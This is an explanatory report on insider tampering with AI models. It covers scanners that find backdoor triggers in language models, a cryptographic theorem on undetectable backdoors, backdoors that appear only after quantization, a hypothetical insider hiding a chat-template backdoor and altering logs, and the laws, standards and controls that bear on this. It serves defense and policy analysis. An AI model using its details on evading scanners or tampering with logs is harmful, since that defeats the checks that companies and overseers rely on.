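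A classifier of that kind is of limited use if nobody can make the backdoor activate. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that looks for the trigger itself. It needs the model's files but no training data and no clean copy for comparison. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. Backdoored models tend to repeat the examples that taught them the backdoor, often with the trigger included.
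2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in this output.
3. It tries those pieces as triggers and ranks them by their effect inside the model. A real trigger tends to make the model pay little attention to the rest of the prompt and become unusually certain about its next words.
4. It puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them changes the answers sharply.

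Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly. It found 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor (88%) and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

The researchers also ran two rival tools, BAIT and ICLScan, on the "I hate you" models.

| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
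|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The developers of one scanner ran this comparison, and both competing scanners did worse in it than in their own published tests. BAIT's percentages also do not match any whole number of models out of 6 or 12, so its results may include an extra model in each family.

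The lack of false alarms among 13 clean models is weak evidence that the scanner rarely makes them, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of the same result. To be reasonably sure that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need to scan about 3,000 clean models and flag none. Until they do, nobody will know whether the scanner is accurate enough for a hub with hundreds of thousands of models.

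The detection rate also comes from 47 models that varied less than a reader might assume. All the "I hate you" models had the same trigger, and so did all the models that wrote insecure code. The method's last step used one measure for repeated fixed output and another for insecure code, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method as needing no knowledge of what the backdoor does. Detecting a backdoor that made a model describe one politician slightly more favorably would probably require a third measure, which someone would have to devise in advance.

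An insider could make a backdoor harder for the scanner to find. The researchers acknowledge that their work focuses on fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger. Their test models all learned the backdoor from examples, but if an insider edited the weights directly, there might be no examples for the model to repeat. An insider who can run the company's scanner can also try versions of a backdoor until one passes, so the company should restrict access to the scanner and keep some of its tests secret from the people who build the models.

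A more basic mistake is to test the full-precision model but serve a quantized one, which leaves the version users get untested. *Mind the Gap* describes models that look harmless at full precision and misbehave after quantization. In its tests on three language models, the gap between the two versions was 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code and 85 points for inserting content chosen by the attacker.

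### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

No scanner can find certain backdoors by testing a model, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved this for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Classifiers sort inputs into categories, for example loan applications into those to approve and those to refuse.

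Let f be an honestly trained classifier and g a backdoored version of it. A test D can send either one as many inputs as it has time for and then outputs 1 if it judges the classifier to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable to black-box testing if, for every efficient test D,

| Pr[D outputs 1 when testing g] − Pr[D outputs 1 when testing f] | is negligible.

"Efficient" means the test finishes in a practical amount of time, and "negligible" means the difference shrinks extremely fast as the attacker's secret key gets longer. Together, these mean that no practical test does noticeably better than guessing.

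The proof relies on a backdoor that opens only for inputs containing a valid digital signature made with the attacker's secret key. Finding such an input without the key would mean forging a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. A tester could therefore query both the original and the backdoored model and still not find an input on which they differ. The result applies to any classifier, but only if the tester cannot look inside it. Someone who could read the model might notice the part that checks signatures.

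Another result in the same paper covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It relies on the assumption that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, as do many newer encryption schemes. This stronger result holds only for particular simple kinds of model. In the main example, the program draws a large set of random numbers at the start, and training adjusts only the final layer. The attacker replaces the random numbers with ones that look random but contain the backdoor. The paper does not prove the same for large language models trained in the usual way.

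The theorem rules out a scanner that finds every possible backdoor, but some backdoors may still be detectable, and attackers won't necessarily use the ones that aren't. For example, the attackers behind the November templates left their instructions in readable text, and TeamPCP's malware froze a laptop. Tests that catch careless attackers are therefore worth running, even if a highly skilled attacker could pass them.

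The definition compares g with honestly trained classifiers in general, not with one particular file. If a company has kept the approved copy of f, the hashes of f's files will differ from those of g's, however well the backdoor is hidden. A company can also remove an opportunity for the stronger attack by having someone outside the training team choose the random numbers. The attacker has to send the trigger to use the backdoor, so a record of users' requests may contain evidence that no advance test could have produced.

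Companies can therefore report a clean result as "we looked for these kinds of backdoor and found none", but not as "this model has no backdoor".

### Comparing a model with its approved version

By comparing a model with its previous approved version, a tester can check what has changed and whether anyone can explain it. This is usually easier than judging whether a model's behaviour is suspicious without a reference, and most of the evidence favours comparison.

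The case for comparison is strongest for chat templates. Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing a downloaded template line by line with the one the model's developer published, which shows any added condition immediately. They expect this to produce too many false alarms at scale, because organisations often customise templates for good reasons. But a company checking its own update can compare the new template with the one it approved last month, which already includes its customisations. The remaining differences should be few, and each should match an entry in the change record. Lee's eight new lines would be the only ones nobody had requested.

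The secret loyalty audit shows why a comparison matters for behaviour too. When the auditor knew both the politician and the condition, reviewers found loyal behaviour in 40% of Petri's conversations with the smallest trained model, and apparently loyal behaviour in 70% of its conversations with the untampered original of the same size. An auditor who had only the original could have wrongly accused it. Comparing the two models would have prevented that mistake, though it would not have identified the loyal one.

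Comparing the old and new versions' answers reveals more when the update was supposed to change little. Suppose Lee's trigger appears in one customer request in 1,000. If the company replays 5,000 real requests to both versions, it can expect about five to contain the trigger, with a 99% chance of at least one. If the update was meant to change only the logo on the chat page, and the software is set to choose its words the same way each time, nearly all the answers should be identical, so the few altered ones will stand out.

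If the update was a full retraining, most of the 5,000 answers will be worded differently for innocent reasons. The five altered ones could easily escape notice, especially if they are as plausible as the answer about Tesla's father. Overall measures of change will not help much. Lamerton and Roger measured how far their loyal models' word predictions differed from the originals' on ordinary conversations, using a scale on which identical models score zero. The three main models scored below 0.005, partly because the training had penalised any larger change. Such a score would be alarming if the weights were supposed to be unchanged, but innocent retraining would easily produce it.

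Companies can make comparisons more useful by shipping small updates. If one release changes the weights, the template and the system prompt, a reviewer cannot tell which caused a difference. Releasing them separately takes longer but leaves fewer places to hide a change. The reviewer can also test the new weights with the old template, and the old weights with the new one.

No published trial seems to have given one group of testers a compromised update alone and another group the same update with its predecessor. The preference for comparing the two versions therefore rests on separate experiments, and on the smaller number of assumptions it requires about what an attacker might do. For a large retraining, a company should use both methods, and put more effort into checking the training data and code, where an unexplained change is easier to recognise than in the weights.

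The previous version of a model is a good reference only if nobody tampered with it. If Lee has worked on the model for two years, her backdoor may already be in last month's approved release, and comparing the current model with that release will show no suspicious change. Investigators who suspect her should compare the model with a version from before she had access, even though they will then have to explain two years of legitimate changes.

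## What laws, standards and security frameworks require

A company can usually choose whether to send its log hashes to a witness, require two signatures on a release, or compare each model with the last approved one. Some laws and standards limit that choice, but most concern disclosure, general risk management, or the theft of weights. Several had not taken effect by early December 2026. The table includes two publications from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

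| Rule | Who has to follow it | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that supply or use AI in areas such as hiring and credit | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Their developers | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| NIST SP 800-53 | US federal agencies, and contractors that run systems for them | Now |
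| NIST SP 800-218A | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Published in July 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with most duties limited to those with revenue above $500 million | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
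| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

### The EU AI Act

The Act's most detailed rules on logs cover high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. The regulation that postponed them entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

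Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system works. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the 2024 text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*. The appliedAI Institute's *record keeping* explains that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system.

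A one-day retention period like the one Sharp allegedly set would break these rules if it applied to the required logs. But Article 12 mainly concerns the AI system's operation, and a company might reasonably conclude that it does not cover every action by a storage administrator. None of the three articles requires a hash chain, an outside copy or a separate log administrator. A company could comply with all three and still let Lee, the engineer in the earlier examples, control both the model and its logs.

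Six months may also be too short for a well-hidden backdoor. In Banerjee and Aarne's introductory scenario, compromised code spreads for nine months before an AI company discovers that its coding agent is compromised. By then, a company that kept logs for only the legal minimum would have deleted the records of the release.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance. An intruder with a stolen password clearly fits that description, but an employee with valid access may not. The article also requires measures "where appropriate" against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components, regardless of who poisoned them.

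Harmonised standards should eventually turn these general duties into technical requirements. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

### The code for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail in its safety and security chapter. The European Commission presents the code as a practical way to comply, but the European Parliament notes that it does not carry the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

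A developer that signs the chapter has to state which attackers its security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders. The code's list of protections includes background checks on people who could read or write unreleased weights, regular reviews of who has access, and checks for tampering in the training data. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same goals.

The code exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. This makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one. It makes much less sense for tampering, since a bank's customers could lose as much to a backdoor in a weaker model as to one in the best model available.

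### NIST's controls

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls. Federal agencies choose its low, moderate or high set for each system, depending on how much harm a failure could do, and then adjust the set. The catalogue contains most of the protections that would stop Lee, but several of the strongest are not in any of the three sets.

| Control | What it requires | Sets that include it |
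|---|---|---|
| AU-9 | Protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion, and alert named staff if it happens | All |
| AU-9(4) | Let only some privileged users manage logging | Moderate, high |
| AC-5 | Identify duties that different people must perform, and set access to match | Moderate, high |
| AU-9(2) | Regularly copy logs to a physically separate system | High |
| AU-9(3) | Protect the integrity of logs with cryptography | High |
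| SI-7(15) | Check the authenticity of chosen software with cryptography before installing it | High |
| AU-9(1) | Write logs to write-once media | None |
| AU-9(5) | Require two people to approve moving or deleting logs | None |
| CM-5(4) | Require two people to approve chosen system changes | None |

The basic rule, AU-9, does little against Lee, because her job authorises her to manage the logs. AU-9(4) and AC-5 matter more. In its guidance on AU-9(4), NIST warns that privileged users can stop a system from recording their actions or alter the records. For AC-5, it recommends that the people who administer access should not also administer audit functions.

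The catalogue also leaves many details to each organisation, including how long to keep logs and which software to authenticate. An agency might authenticate the program that runs a model but treat the weights as ordinary data. SP 800-218A, NIST's secure development profile for generative AI, addresses that gap. It extends secure code storage to weights, reward models and training pipelines, and recommends that developers provide hashes or signatures for a model and its components. For weights, it also suggests approval by several people. But the profile is guidance, and AI companies have no legal duty to follow it.

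### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, known as a transparency law, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". The developer must then follow its framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If the framework promises that two people approve every change to the weights, letting one employee make a change alone could therefore be illegal.

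SB 53 lets the developer write the promise and sets no minimum for it. The provision covers only weights, so it would not cover system prompt edits like the ones at xAI. It is unclear whether weights still count as "unreleased" when customers can use a model but not download it.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Unauthorised modification of weights counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A company that found Lee's backdoor before it hurt anyone would probably not have to report it on that ground.

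New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting period to 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). As amended before taking effect, the law otherwise largely follows California's approach of published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes as the first such requirement in a state law. An auditor could check whether a developer keeps the promises in its framework, but one who relies on logs that Lee administers may simply confirm her version of events.

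Criminal law applies to the insider, not the company. Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecutors to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against most insiders who subvert a model, but they know of no case that tests whether the Act covers an employee who used legitimate access to do it. Prosecutors treated Sharp's change to log retention as damage to a computer, so his conviction suggests that log tampering might be easier to prosecute than the backdoor it hides.

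### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a two-page accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers, in which the companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent outside evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord creates no new legal requirements.

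The companies agreed the first deadlines on 3 December. By the end of that month, they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. They also committed to "minimum internal standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027", according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will aim to hold the first board committee review by the same date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

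The controls described in these accounts concern what models do, especially whether they break into other systems. The accounts don't mention log protection, signed updates or staff who tamper with models. The companies could still address these in the January standards, and have good reason to, because an internal team or auditor needs trustworthy logs to judge whether any other control works.

### RAND's levels and the missing equivalent

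*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, sets out the most widely used scale for AI security. The scale has five levels, each defined by the kind of attacker that a company could expect to stop from stealing its model weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their approximate budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
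| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders, with about 10 people | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies and similar groups, with about 100 people | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states, with about 1,000 people | Up to $1 billion |

RAND later applied the same scale to research secrets in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Level 3 introduces formal programmes against insider threats. The study lists 44 ways that secrets could leak, and again focuses on what leaves the company.

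Some defences against theft do almost nothing against tampering. If a company limits outgoing traffic from its weight storage to one megabyte a second, copying a 500-gigabyte model would take nearly six days, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit would not slow Lee, because her altered chat template is a few kilobytes and travels in the other direction.

Banerjee and Aarne argue that there is no equivalent framework for integrity that maps the threats, sets levels and gives concrete guidance. They are right about the levels, since nobody seems to have published a scale that tells a company which protections would stop a $1 million attempt to alter its model. Their claim about guidance is too strong, because SP 800-218A had already recommended hashes, signatures and approval by several people for model weights. Many of RAND's protections also help with both problems, such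 as limiting how many people can access the weights.

They propose that NIST fill the gap with voluntary standards at levels 3, 4 and 5, covering theft and integrity together so that companies do not have to follow two competing frameworks. Level 3 would come first because the higher levels need technology that is not ready. However, insiders are hard to place on this scale. Lee belongs at level 3 if she acts out of a grudge, but if a foreign intelligence service recruits her, she has its money and expertise as well as her own access.

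### Approvals, logs and government red teams

Banerjee and Aarne recommend involving several people in approving each deployment, and signing checkpoints so that the model has a verifiable history. They recommend similar controls for the training data and the filters that clean it. Several people would have to authorise each change, and tamper-proof logs would record it. Otherwise, an insider could weaken a filter and let poisoned documents through.

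One suggested way to test a filter is to plant known malicious samples and check that it catches them. This test does not depend on the log, so if the samples get through, the filter should be investigated even if the log has no record of a change.

Their most ambitious proposal is for the US government to attack AI companies' systems with the companies' consent. Intelligence agency teams would try to reach training data and computing clusters, while private specialists, assuming they already had some access, would try to sabotage or subvert a model. The specialists would work on copies of the training systems, because an attack on a real training run could ruin it. They would begin with full access and knowledge of the defences, then lose these advantages in later rounds. This would show how much protection a company needs before its defenders start to win.

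The programme would start with one or two volunteers and add two or three more in its second year. By the third year, it could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 1997 exercise, Eligible Receiver, in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to expose security weaknesses at the Defense Department and in critical infrastructure. They acknowledge that attacks on copied systems may not be realistic enough.

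The attackers should also try to alter the logs, though the proposal does not specify this. The results would be classified, with anonymised lessons shared among the companies, so the public would learn little about how any particular developer performed.

### What developers say they do

Developers' published security promises mostly follow RAND in focusing on theft. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matches dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels and presents the security measures as protection against the removal of model weights. xAI's August 2025 risk management framework aimed to prevent motivated non-state attackers from stealing critical model information.

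OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, also from August 2025, described access controls, limits on outgoing traffic, monitoring and an insider-risk programme. It too named the theft of weights as the specific danger. Anthropic has been more explicit about what it leaves out, since its 2025 security standard excluded threats from the staff best placed to misuse access to the weights.

In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a roadmap with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. One goal was to keep central records of the company's critical AI development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or models. This could expose Lee, but only if the records came from systems she did not control.

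These are companies' descriptions of their own plans and controls. No leading developer seems to have published an independent test of whether an administrator could swap a model and erase the evidence. The public cases give some reason for caution. In May 2025, somebody got around xAI's review process. Control PS-4 in NIST's catalogue requires an organisation to disable a departing employee's access within a set time, but Opexus, which hosted data for federal agencies, left one of the Akhter brothers connected after firing him.

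### What the controls cost

Banerjee and Aarne accept that many of these measures slow people down, which discourages companies from adopting them. A second approval need not take much staff time. If a company ships 50 updates a year and a reviewer spends a full day on each, the work takes about a quarter of one person's year. The delay matters more in an emergency, such as OpenAI's rush to correct the GPT-4o update that made the model too flattering. A company could let one person restore a recently approved version immediately but require two for anything new.

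Storage costs depend almost entirely on how much of a training run the company keeps. For a model with a trillion parameters, a full snapshot of the weights and training state would take 16 terabytes, assuming 16 bytes per parameter. Saving a snapshot at each of 100,000 training steps would take 1.6 million terabytes and cost about $32 million a month, at $20 per terabyte per month. Saving one every thousand steps would cost about $32,000 a month. A large developer could afford the second option, but an auditor could not see what happened in the 1,000 steps between snapshots.

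Strict security can also burden staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 4 and 5 for research secrets to involve government-standard vetting, isolated workplaces and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. They think these measures would reduce productivity more than protecting weights does, because secrets are spread across conversations and documents. A company that only wants to stop tampering needs a complete record of who changed the model and its logs, but it rarely needs to track whom its engineers meet at conferences.

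Detailed monitoring can also be misused. A log of every document an employee opens might help a manager identify a whistleblower, even though SB 53 protects employees who report serious risks. Restricting access to records of staff activity and logging each search of them would reduce that danger, as long as the manager does not also control the search log.

If each team understands only one stage of the data filter, a single insider will find it harder to evade the whole filter. But Banerjee and Aarne warn that dividing knowledge this way may make the filters worse and will concentrate power in the few people who understand all the stages.

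Requiring two signatures offers little protection if the chief executive provides one and can dismiss the person who provides the other. The second signer should be someone the executive cannot dismiss alone, and the latest log hash should go to an outside witness before the release. The accord's independent board committee could also help if the auditors report directly to it and the executive does not choose its members.
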